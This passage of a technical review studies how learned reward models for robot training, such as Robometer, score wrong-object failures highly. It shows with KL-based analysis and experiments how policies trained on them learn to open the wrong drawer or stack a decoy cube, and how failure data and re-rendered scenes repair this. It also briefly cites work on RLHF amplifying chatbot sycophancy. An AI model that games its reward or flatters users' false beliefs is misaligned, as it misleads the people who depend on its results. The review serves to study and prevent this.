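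On the second cabinet layout, Robometer tended to rank wrong-object failures above successes. Across 20,992 executions by the initial policy and policies trained from it, the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures was 0.372, while the overall AUROC was 0.813. Of the 16 highest-scoring executions, 13 were wrong-object failures, so even a team that used Robometer only to select its best recordings would have selected mostly failures. The severity of the fault depends on the task, since Robometer gave success-level scores to few of the failures in RRM-Bench-1K that had a missing effect or a broken constraint.

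### Which outcomes become more common

Why did success and wrong-object failures rise together? The answer comes from a standard description of training in which the policy earns reward but pays a penalty for moving away from its initial behaviour. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the initial policy produces execution $\tau$ with probability $\pi_0(\tau)$ and the new policy produces it with probability $\pi(\tau)$, then

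$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}.$$

The divergence is zero when both policies behave identically, and it is large when the new policy often does things that the initial policy rarely did. KL-regularised training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $r$ is the learned score of an execution and $\beta$ is the cost of moving away. A large $\beta$ means weak optimisation, because the policy stays close to where it started.

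To find the best policy, put both terms in one sum:

$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\left[r(\tau) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\right] = -\beta\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}.$$

Apart from a constant, the right-hand side is $-\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and a distribution proportional to $\pi_0(\tau)e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore

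$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each execution by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, whether or not the robot did the task.

Under weak optimisation, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. Let $p_0(c)$ be the initial share of executions with outcome $c$, let $\bar r_c$ be their mean score, and let $\bar r$ be the mean over all executions. The new share is then approximately

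$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left[1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right].$$

An outcome becomes more common if its mean score is above the overall mean. In the first drawer experiment, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all executions 0.32, so the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. With $\beta = 2$, the approximation predicts that successes rise from 17.2% to 20.0% of executions, wrong-object failures rise from 14.1% to 16.1%, and other failures fall from 68.8% to 63.9%.

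Ranking successes higher would not have prevented this. If every success had scored 0.90, the overall mean would have risen only to about 0.36, still far below the 0.61 given to wrong-object failures. Low-scoring attempts were so common that almost any attempt in which a drawer opened scored above average.

The same comparison applies later in training, with means taken over the executions the policy now produces. As the overall mean rises, an outcome that scored above it can fall below it and start to become less frequent. Robometer training raised the mean score by only 0.137, to about 0.46, so wrong-object failures still scored well above average when training ended. Stopping earlier would have produced fewer of these failures but also fewer successes. On the second layout, both had increased at every checkpoint the researchers evaluated.

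The training algorithm limits the size of each update instead of applying this penalty, so the formula is an approximation. Luo and colleagues tested it by reweighting the 512 initial executions until their mean score had risen as much as it did in training. The formula predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Across eight runs, they rose by an average of 10.0 and 10.2 points. The prediction for wrong-object failures may have been too low because training can teach the policy new behaviour, while reweighting can only change how often it does things it already did.

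In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the same condition for chatbots that agree with a user's false belief. Under weak optimisation, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers earn a higher mean reward than corrections. They also show that the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the original model agrees, so this kind of reweighting has little effect on a model that almost never agrees.

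### When success starts to fall

When $\beta$ is small, the exponential factor gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring executions. The effect of strong optimisation therefore depends on which outcome is most common among them, and mean scores are not enough to predict it.

Suppose 20% of initial executions are successes that score 0.7, 10% are wrong-object failures that score 0.8, and 70% are other failures that score 0.1. The formula gives these shares:

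| Strength of optimisation | Success | Wrong object | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Weak ($\beta = 1$) | 29% | 16% | 55% |
| Moderate ($\beta = 0.2$) | 50% | 41% | 9% |
| Strong ($\beta = 0.05$) | 21% | 79% | 0% |

The success rate rises while there are still many low-scoring failures to replace. Once these are nearly gone, wrong-object failures can become more common only by replacing successes, so the success rate falls.

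Luo and colleagues observed this decline in a simpler form of training. They froze a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise, and trained only a selector that chose one of 24 fixed noise patterns for the policy to start from. In two drawer runs with one of their training algorithms, Robometer's mean score more than doubled. Wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts in one run and from 14 to 53 in the other, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4. A team that monitors success would notice this decline, but it could easily miss the earlier stage, when successes and wrong-object failures are both rising.

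The selector experiments used Robometer and a similarity reward called LIV on both of the study's tasks. Across 26 settings, the rank correlation between the formula's predictions and the measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. The predictions relied partly on the runs' own results, because the researchers set the strength of optimisation from the reward gain that each run had achieved. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 20 runs, including all five drawer runs with Robometer but none of the six with LIV.

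### Predicting which cube the robot will stack

Luo and colleagues ran a stricter test by predicting the result before training. They used the cube-stacking task described earlier, in which the robot has to place a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a decoy alone. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position. When the researchers swapped the target with a decoy of a similar red, the share of stacks that used the cube in the first position hardly changed. In one of the two scenes, it went from 74% to 78%.

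A policy like this cannot easily stack the decoy more often without stacking the target less often, so the relevant comparison is between the mean scores for stacking each. Robometer tended to give higher scores for a cube from the second position, so the prediction depended on which cube was there.

The researchers predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase when the target was in the first position and the similar decoy was in the second. Training with Robometer raised them from 20% to 69%, while training with a ground-truth reward eliminated them. The researchers predicted no increase with the two cubes swapped, and Robometer training reduced wrong-object stacks from 18% to zero and raised success to 88%. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because both cases used the same cubes, reward model and training method.

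In the remaining arrangement, the target was in the first position and the decoy was sometimes the similar red and sometimes blue. Robometer gave blue decoys low scores. Applying the formula to each colour separately would lead to the prediction that the robot would learn to favour the decoy whenever it was red. The researchers instead assumed that the policy would learn a single position preference from both colours together, and predicted that it would favour the target with either decoy. It did, and wrong-object stacks again fell from 18% to zero. Predicting well therefore requires knowing which choices the policy can learn separately, as well as the scores.

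### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turned the comparison into a check that a team can run before any training:

1. Run the initial policy once on the evaluation tasks.
2. Sort the executions into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures.
3. Use the candidate reward model to score them all.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the executions they compete with.

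On the drawer task, wrong-object failures are compared with the mean of all executions, because they can replace any other execution. On the stacking task, they are compared with stacks of the target. The table gives the scores and outcomes for seven of the nine studies in which the researchers applied the check. The last column is the change under the learned reward minus the change under the ground-truth reward.

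| Study | Mean score, wrong object | Mean score, comparison | Increase predicted? | Wrong-object rate | Difference from ground truth, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% | +9.7 |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, second layout, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 17% → 20% | +5.3 |
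| Stacking, similar decoy in second position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% | +68.8 |
| Stacking, similar decoy in first position | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, both decoy colours | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |

The other two studies tested a repaired version of Robometer's reward, and the check predicted no increase in either. All nine predictions were right, and the researchers made all but two of them before training. Those two were for the drawer studies that trained directly on Robometer's success probability.

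The nine-out-of-nine result is limited evidence because the studies cover only two simulated tasks, and only the drawer task also has trials on a physical robot. Four of the studies start from the same drawer policy, so they share its executions and differ only in the reward. The check also predicts only the direction of the change, not its size. RoboReward-8B and Robometer's recipe had much smaller gaps between the two mean scores than Robometer's success probability did, yet they increased wrong-object failures by about as much.

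The check needs only 120 to 512 executions, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. Labelling the outcomes takes the most effort. A simulator can do it automatically, but on a physical robot somebody has to watch the videos. That is practical for a few hundred executions but not for every attempt in training, which is why teams use learned rewards.

The team must also decide which behaviours to label. A check for wrong drawers would miss a robot that opens the right drawer but breaks the handle, unless broken handles had their own category. Choosing the comparison also takes judgement. With the similar decoy in the first position, stacking it earned 0.52 on average, while the average across all executions was 0.34, so anyone comparing it with the overall mean would have wrongly predicted an increase in decoy stacking.

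The initial policy must also produce a failure before anyone can score it. *SOLE-R1* (2026) describes experiments on 40 tasks in which policies started with random movements and learned only from a reward model's scores. When that model was a general-purpose VLM such as GPT-5 or Gemini, failed training runs mostly ended with high predicted progress and little real success. Random movements are unlikely to include many of the behaviours that later earned those scores, so checking the first few hundred executions might well have missed the problem. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports a similar case in nut assembly, where a VLM's reward rose throughout training but the policy never completed the task. In cases like these, a team would need to repeat the check on a sample of new executions during training.

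### A misleading cue or an unidentified drawer?

Robometer may have rewarded the wrong drawer because an opening drawer looks like progress, or because the model did not work out which drawer the instruction named. The changed-instruction test mentioned earlier helps to separate the two explanations. Luo and colleagues ran it on 3,584 stored drawer executions, with these results:

| Instruction | Mean score, robot opened the middle drawer | Mean score, robot opened only the upper drawer |
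|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| Open the bottom drawer | 0.761 | 0.641 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.012 | 0.017 |

Asking for a cup reduced the score almost to zero, so the score clearly depends on the type of task. But when the instruction changed from opening the middle drawer to opening the top one, executions that had opened the top drawer scored slightly lower instead of much higher, and those that had opened the middle drawer scored higher.

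RoboReward-8B also gave a higher mean score to opening the middle drawer when the instruction named the top one, 4.91 out of 5 compared with 4.83. This comparison is weaker evidence because it involves different executions. A successful robot had opened the middle drawer by at least 54 mm, while a wrong-object failure needed only 20 mm of extra movement. A wider opening might earn a higher score under any drawer instruction.

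The open upper drawer also fits the definition of a spurious cue, since it raises the score even though the robot fails the task with or without it. When the researchers re-rendered the initial policy's executions with the unnamed drawers back in their starting positions, the mean score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19. The arm's movements were unchanged, so purposeful motion alone did not account for most of the original score. Part of the drop could be because the re-rendered images look unusual, as they show an arm pulling at a drawer that does not move.

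Both explanations can be true, but a misleading cue alone is not enough to explain the scores. If Robometer identified the right drawer and only added extra reward for any open drawer, changing the instruction would leave that extra reward in place and shift the rest to the newly named drawer. Instead, the scores moved slightly in the opposite direction.

Luo and colleagues subtracted each execution's score under the top-drawer instruction from its score under the middle-drawer instruction. This would cancel any credit given equally under both instructions and should reveal any usable information the model had about which drawer was meant. The resulting score was worse than the original. It ranked successes below wrong-object failures in about four out of five comparisons (AUROC 0.19).

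## Repairing the reward with failure data and re-rendered scenes

Changing the instruction at scoring time did not repair Robometer's drawer scores. Engineers can instead change the examples a reward model learns from, or the images it receives.

Most robot recordings show successes, and training on successes alone can't rule out a cue that they all share. Suppose every training video shows a drawer being closed in a lit room. The rules "drawer closed", "lamp on" and "arm near the drawer" all fit the final frames. Adding failures from a dark room doesn't rule out the lamp rule, because the lamp still separates successes from failures. A failure counts against that rule only if the lamp is on. Even then, the model could learn "drawer closed and lamp on", which fits all of these examples but rejects a drawer closed in the dark. To rule that out, the data must also contain successes with the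 lamp off.

In *On-Robot Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Contrastive Rewards* (2024), a model trained only on the order of frames gave a high value to an image because the arm was in the same pose as in the goal picture. Adding contrasting negative examples made the model respond to the position of the block instead. *Visual Backtracking Teleoperation* (2022) describes an early way to collect such examples. Operators grasping a T-shirt deliberately recorded failures and recoveries that looked similar to the successes.

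### Making failures out of successes

Recording failures takes robot time, so Lee and colleagues made failure examples for RoboReward's training data from existing successes. They used two methods, neither of which alters the original images.

The first method, relabelling, keeps the video and changes the instruction. A VLM describes the video, and a language model proposes other instructions that the robot's behaviour fulfils only partly or not at all. If the robot put a pepper in a pot, the video gets partial credit for "place pepper in the shelf" because the robot did move the pepper, but no credit for "clean the pot on the stove". The second method, clipping, keeps the instruction and cuts the video off early. In both cases a VLM checks the grade, from 1 for no success to 5 for perfect completion, and discards doubtful examples. The process is too slow to score attempts during policy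 training, so the researchers used it once to produce training data for a faster model.

Relabelling discourages reliance on visual cues because the same video appears with both high and low grades. If every video came with one matching and one mismatched instruction, a model that ignored the instruction could do no better than chance. But a model can reject a mismatched instruction such as "clean the pot" from the type of action alone, as Robometer did with the cup instruction. To learn which drawer an instruction refers to, a model needs examples in which the action is right and only the drawer is wrong.

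Clipping demonstrations short breaks the link between success and the room, since the same room now appears with low grades too. However, elapsed time and distance travelled still predict the grade, because a shorter clip ends earlier and contains less motion. Clipping may also introduce a new cue, since a clip often stops while the arm is moving, whereas a complete demonstration may end with the arm at rest.

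Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on different data mixtures to measure what each method contributed. Every mixture included successful demonstrations and attempts from RoboArena, a collection of real policy tests with natural failures and human scores. The table gives the average error in grades, so lower is better. The figures for the untrained model come from the same benchmark.

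| Training data | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| None (original VLM) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and successful demonstrations | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus relabelled videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus relabelled and clipped videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training without the constructed failures made the model worse on the whole benchmark, which is direct evidence that data dominated by successes can damage a reward model. Adding both kinds of constructed failure made the model better than it was before training.

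The constructed failures made almost no difference on RoboArena's natural attempts, though. The rest of the benchmark contains failures made by the same relabelling and clipping process, although people checked every test example. The large gain therefore shows that the model learned to judge that kind of failure, but it is weaker evidence that the model can judge natural failures. The FailBench study found that specialised detectors often do poorly on natural failures.

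The full recipe produced a useful reward for a real robot arm. Lee and colleagues trained policies on two tasks that were new to the larger, 8-billion-parameter RoboReward model and tested each policy 20 times.

| Reward used in training | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
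| Human success labels | 75% | 90% |

These policies did much better than those trained with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general-purpose VLM for robotics. The test did not include a version of RoboReward without constructed failures, so it does not show how much of the advantage came from those failures. Relabelling also did not stop RoboReward-8B from amplifying the wrong-drawer failures described in the previous section.

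*TrustRoboReward* adds questions about what the videos show to this data. The paper argues that a model trained only to grade progress can score well through spurious correlations, so the researchers also trained theirs to judge answers about objects, actions and the state of the scene. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 73.0 out of 100 at grading such answers, compared with 71.0 for RoboReward at the same size. The gain is small, and the main ablations don't show whether the questions caused it, because they vary only how the researchers cleaned the labels. None of these results measures whether the model became less sensitive to a particular cue.

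### Adding real failures to the prompt

Tian and colleagues argue that constructed failures cannot replace recordings of robots failing. They tested three reward models (ReWiND, GVL running on GPT-5, and Robo-Dopamine) on 723 RoboArena tasks, each with two to six attempts that a human evaluator had scored from 0 to 100. For every pair of attempts with different human scores, they checked whether the model ranked the two in the same order as the evaluator.

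On pick-and-place tasks, the models agreed with the human ranking in 72% to 77% of pairs. Agreement fell to between 52% and 62% on tool-use tasks; guessing would give 50% on either. The tool-use range is less certain because it comes from only 47 tasks, compared with 427 for pick-and-place.

Part of the decline could come from missing visual evidence, since contact between a tool and a surface can be hard to see. Tian and colleagues reply that people judge these attempts accurately without force or touch sensors. Such sensors are therefore often unnecessary, but an evaluator who watched the robot in person may still have seen more than its cameras recorded.

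They then tried to improve GVL by adding examples of failure to its prompt. Written descriptions of common failures had little effect. Adding images from real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, where the error was often obvious, such as a missed grasp or the wrong object. The images did not help on the hardest tasks.

On those tasks, the model did better when given examples of how the reward should change over time. The researchers made these examples by having GVL score the same pair of attempts ten times and keeping a set of scores that agreed with the human preference. They put the scores for the worse attempt in the prompt, and accuracy on pouring and tool use rose by about 10%. In one case, a robot dropped a whiteboard wiper, and GVL lowered its score sharply only after it was given such an example.

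The examples came from the same tasks as the attempts being judged, and the scores had been selected using human preferences. Some of the gain may therefore come from information about how people judge those tasks, which a team would not have for a new task.

### Four sources of failure

*The Right Kind of Wrong* compares ways of collecting failures when time is limited. The researchers gathered failures from four sources for five tasks on a real robot arm.

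| Source | How the failures arise | Who labels them | Examples per task in the reward used for policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinesthetic teaching | An operator guides the arm by hand, resets the objects and replays the motion | A person | 5 |
| Policy attempts | An existing policy tries the task on the robot | A person | 10 |
| Human video | Somebody fails the task with their own hands | A person | 10 |
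| Simulation | A script alters one stage of a successful demonstration | The simulator | 10 |

Kinesthetic teaching takes the most time per example, and policy attempts take about half as long. Human video doesn't need a robot. In simulation, somebody has to build the scene once, but each new failure then takes almost no work. Each set also included some successes, and all four versions of the reward model learned from the same successful robot demonstrations.

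The researchers adapted a separate copy of Robometer for each source. They left its vision encoder unchanged and trained the parts that interpret the encoder's output, as Lee and colleagues had done with RoboReward. Such training can change how much weight a model gives a visible feature, but it can't recover a detail the encoder has discarded.

### The cups that were already stacked

The researchers used the rewards to train policies on three of the tasks: removing a lid, pouring, and stacking cups. The original reward failed most clearly on cup stacking. Some cups were already stacked when an attempt began, and the original Robometer predicted progress of about 0.5 before the robot had moved any cup. After training with this reward, the policy's success rate fell from 45% to 5%.

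Each figure comes from 20 trials, so successes fell from 9 to 1. Chance variation between trials is unlikely to explain a drop that large ($p \approx 0.008$ by Fisher's exact test), but the training settings list only one random seed, and another training run might have ended differently.

The paper attributes the fall to Robometer rewarding the scene rather than the task. The high starting score supports that explanation, but it may not be complete. The reward combined Robometer's progress score with a human signal, which subtracted 1 point per step until a person marked the attempt as successful. If the two parts were added, as in Robometer's published recipe, a constant score of 0.5 would halve the penalty for each unfinished step. That would weaken the incentive to finish but not remove it. Since the policy ended up worse than it started, the score probably also favoured some unsuccessful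 behaviour, or the weakened signal made training unstable. Removing the stacked cups from the images and rescoring the same attempts would show how much the cups contributed to the score.

Average success across the three tasks was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73.3% with the four adapted versions. Kinesthetic teaching had the highest average, 73.3%, so its policies must have stacked the cups in at least 20% of trials, even if they succeeded every time on the other two tasks. The same minimum applies to simulated failures, which led to 60% success on pouring and an average of at least 60%. The averages don't imply a minimum for human video or policy attempts.

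Each average comes from 60 trials, and the best source produced 44 successes against 36 for the worst, a difference that could easily be chance. The result is therefore stronger evidence for collecting some failures than for collecting them from any particular source. It also does not show that an adapted Robometer could train a policy alone, because a person still supplied the success signal in every condition.

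### Why more failures can make the reward worse

The researchers also scored 250 recorded attempts by two other policies and found that additional data helped only up to a point. Ten policy attempts per task improved Robometer about as much as five kinesthetic examples, but twenty made it worse than the original model. Simulated failures helped up to ten per task, but with 25 to 30 the model again did worse than the original. Results with human video hardly changed as the amount increased. Larger datasets also meant more training steps, so overtraining could explain the decline instead of the added examples.

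The look of the simulation mattered more as simulated examples made up more of the data. With five examples per task, untextured objects worked as well as a realistic reconstruction of the scene. With ten, the realistic version improved the reward, while the untextured version made it worse than the original. This may be because the model had begun to associate the untextured rendering with failure, as a classifier can when all its negatives come from one source. The two versions also used different simulators, so appearance may not be the only cause.

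Five examples from any source had little effect on GVL, this time running on GPT-4o. This may not conflict with the gains that Tian and colleagues obtained, because they used a newer VLM and their most effective examples had a score for each moment, whereas the examples here had a single grade for the whole attempt.

Scores on the recorded attempts did not reliably predict how well a reward would train a policy. Across 15 combinations of reward and task, the correlation with policy success was 0.40 for ranking attempts and 0.24 for detecting success, and neither was statistically significant. The original Robometer on cup stacking was the only combination that did poorly on both measures, so the test identified the worst reward. On pouring, the reward trained on simulated failures scored an example about the same as the original reward did, but it raised success from 35% to 60%.

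Lee and colleagues had found a much closer relationship between accuracy and policy success, with a correlation of 0.83 on three simulated tasks. Their comparison included an untrained model and versions from different stages of training, which probably differed more in quality than the adapted Robometers did. A test that separates bad rewards from good ones may still be too imprecise to choose among several good ones.

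### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues repaired Robometer's reward without retraining the model. In their drawer and stacking tasks, wrong-object failures scored well because something the instruction did not name had moved. The researchers therefore removed that movement from the images before scoring them:

1. Let the robot finish its attempt, and store the state of the simulator at eight moments.
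2. At each stored moment, return every object that the instruction does not name to its starting pose. Leave the robot and the named objects where they are.
3. Render the picture again from the same camera.
4. Give the eight new pictures and the original instruction to Robometer, and use its final success probability as the reward.

If $a_t$, $n_t$ and $u_t$ are the states of the robot, the named objects and the unnamed objects at time $t$, and $I$ turns a state into a picture, the change is

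$$R\big(I(a_t, n_t, u_t);\, c\big) \;\longrightarrow\; R\big(I(a_t, n_t, u_0);\, c\big).$$

Two attempts with the same starting scene and the same values of $a_t$ and $n_t$ now earn the same reward, wherever the unnamed objects end up. The reward is counterfactually invariant to those objects' movement by construction, so Robometer does not have to learn to ignore it. Earlier sections used the same kind of edit for testing, and here it is applied to every attempt during training.

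When the robot stacks the decoy cube, for example, the new pictures show the decoy back at its starting place and nothing on the wooden block. The mean score for this failure fell from 0.67 to 0.01, while stacks of the target still averaged 0.55. On the drawer task, the reset lowered the mean score for successes only from 0.64 to 0.61, but it brought wrong-object failures below the new overall mean of 0.27.

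Training confirmed both predictions. In the stacking arrangement where ordinary Robometer training had raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%, the repaired reward reduced them to zero and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the drawer task, success rose from 17% to 31% and wrong-object failures rose from 14% to 16%, about the same changes as with the ground-truth reward.

The researchers also ran the drawer policies on the physical arm, with 40 trials for each of three training runs. Policies trained with the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for ordinary Robometer training. The 95% interval for this reduction is about 3 to 23 percentage points. Success rates were similar, at 18.3% with the repaired reward and 17.5% with ordinary training. The trials with the repaired reward took place after the others instead of alternating with them, so a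 change in the setup could have contributed to the difference.

Two controls help explain why the repair worked. In one, the researchers re-rendered the pictures without resetting anything. In the other, they kept the original pictures but gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 millimetre. The table shows the number of attempts with each outcome, with ranges where there were several training runs.

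| Reward used in training | Stacking: success (of 128) | Stacking: wrong object | Drawer: success (of 512) | Drawer: wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 24 | 26 | 88 | 72 |
| Rendered again with reset | 102–106 | 0 | 159–162 | 72–92 |
| Rendered again without reset | 1–29 | 47–91 | 145 | 133 |
| No reward if another object moved | – | – | 25 | 29 |

Rendering alone did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. The strict rule failed because opening one drawer usually disturbs the others a little. Of the initial policy's 88 successes, 85 had moved another drawer by more than a millimetre and would have earned no reward under this rule. The reset returns the other drawers to their places, so the policy still earns credit for the open middle drawer despite these small movements.

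Another repair is to train the reward on outcome labels. Luo and colleagues trained a success classifier for the drawer task on the simulator's labels and used it as the reward on the second cabinet layout. Success rose by about 16 points. Wrong-object failures fell by about 1 point, which is too little to distinguish from zero. This approach requires labelled attempts for each task, whereas the reset requires only extra rendering and scoring.

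### Limits of the reset

The repair requires a simulator that records the position of every object while the policy trains. The trained policy can then be transferred to a real robot, as the drawer policies were, but a robot that learns directly from its own cameras has no recorded positions to restore. An image editor could try to put the objects back in real pictures, but it might leave artifacts or fail to remove objects completely, as described earlier.

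Someone must also decide which objects the task may move. That was easy for one named drawer or one red cube. But an instruction such as "make room on the shelf" doesn't name the objects the robot has to move, so resetting every unnamed object would undo the robot's work in the image. If the robot must move a box to reach a named cup, the reset could put the box back in the way and show it overlapping the robot's arm.

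The reset also hides damage. A robot that knocks over a vase while opening the right drawer would earn the same reward as one that leaves the vase alone, because the vase is upright again in the new pictures. In the drawer experiment, the repaired reward did not lead to more disturbance than the ground-truth reward. The share of all attempts, successful or not, that opened the upper drawer by more than 20 mm rose by 4.7 points with the repaired reward and 5.0 with ground truth, compared with 15.7 for ordinary Robometer. But the ground-truth reward did not penalise side effects either, so a team that cares about them needs a separate penalty based on what actually moved.

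The reset leaves cues from the robot, the named objects and the starting scene in the picture. It would not have repaired the cup-stacking reward, because the misleading stack was there from the start and consisted of the objects named in the task. It also does not teach Robometer which drawer an instruction means. To teach that, Luo and colleagues recommend training on hard negatives in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the scene. They did not retrain Robometer on such examples, so whether this would correct its drawer scores is untested. Relabelling could supply many of these examples with little effort if the new instruction changed only the object, for instance by pairing a video of the middle drawer opening with an instruction to open the upper one.
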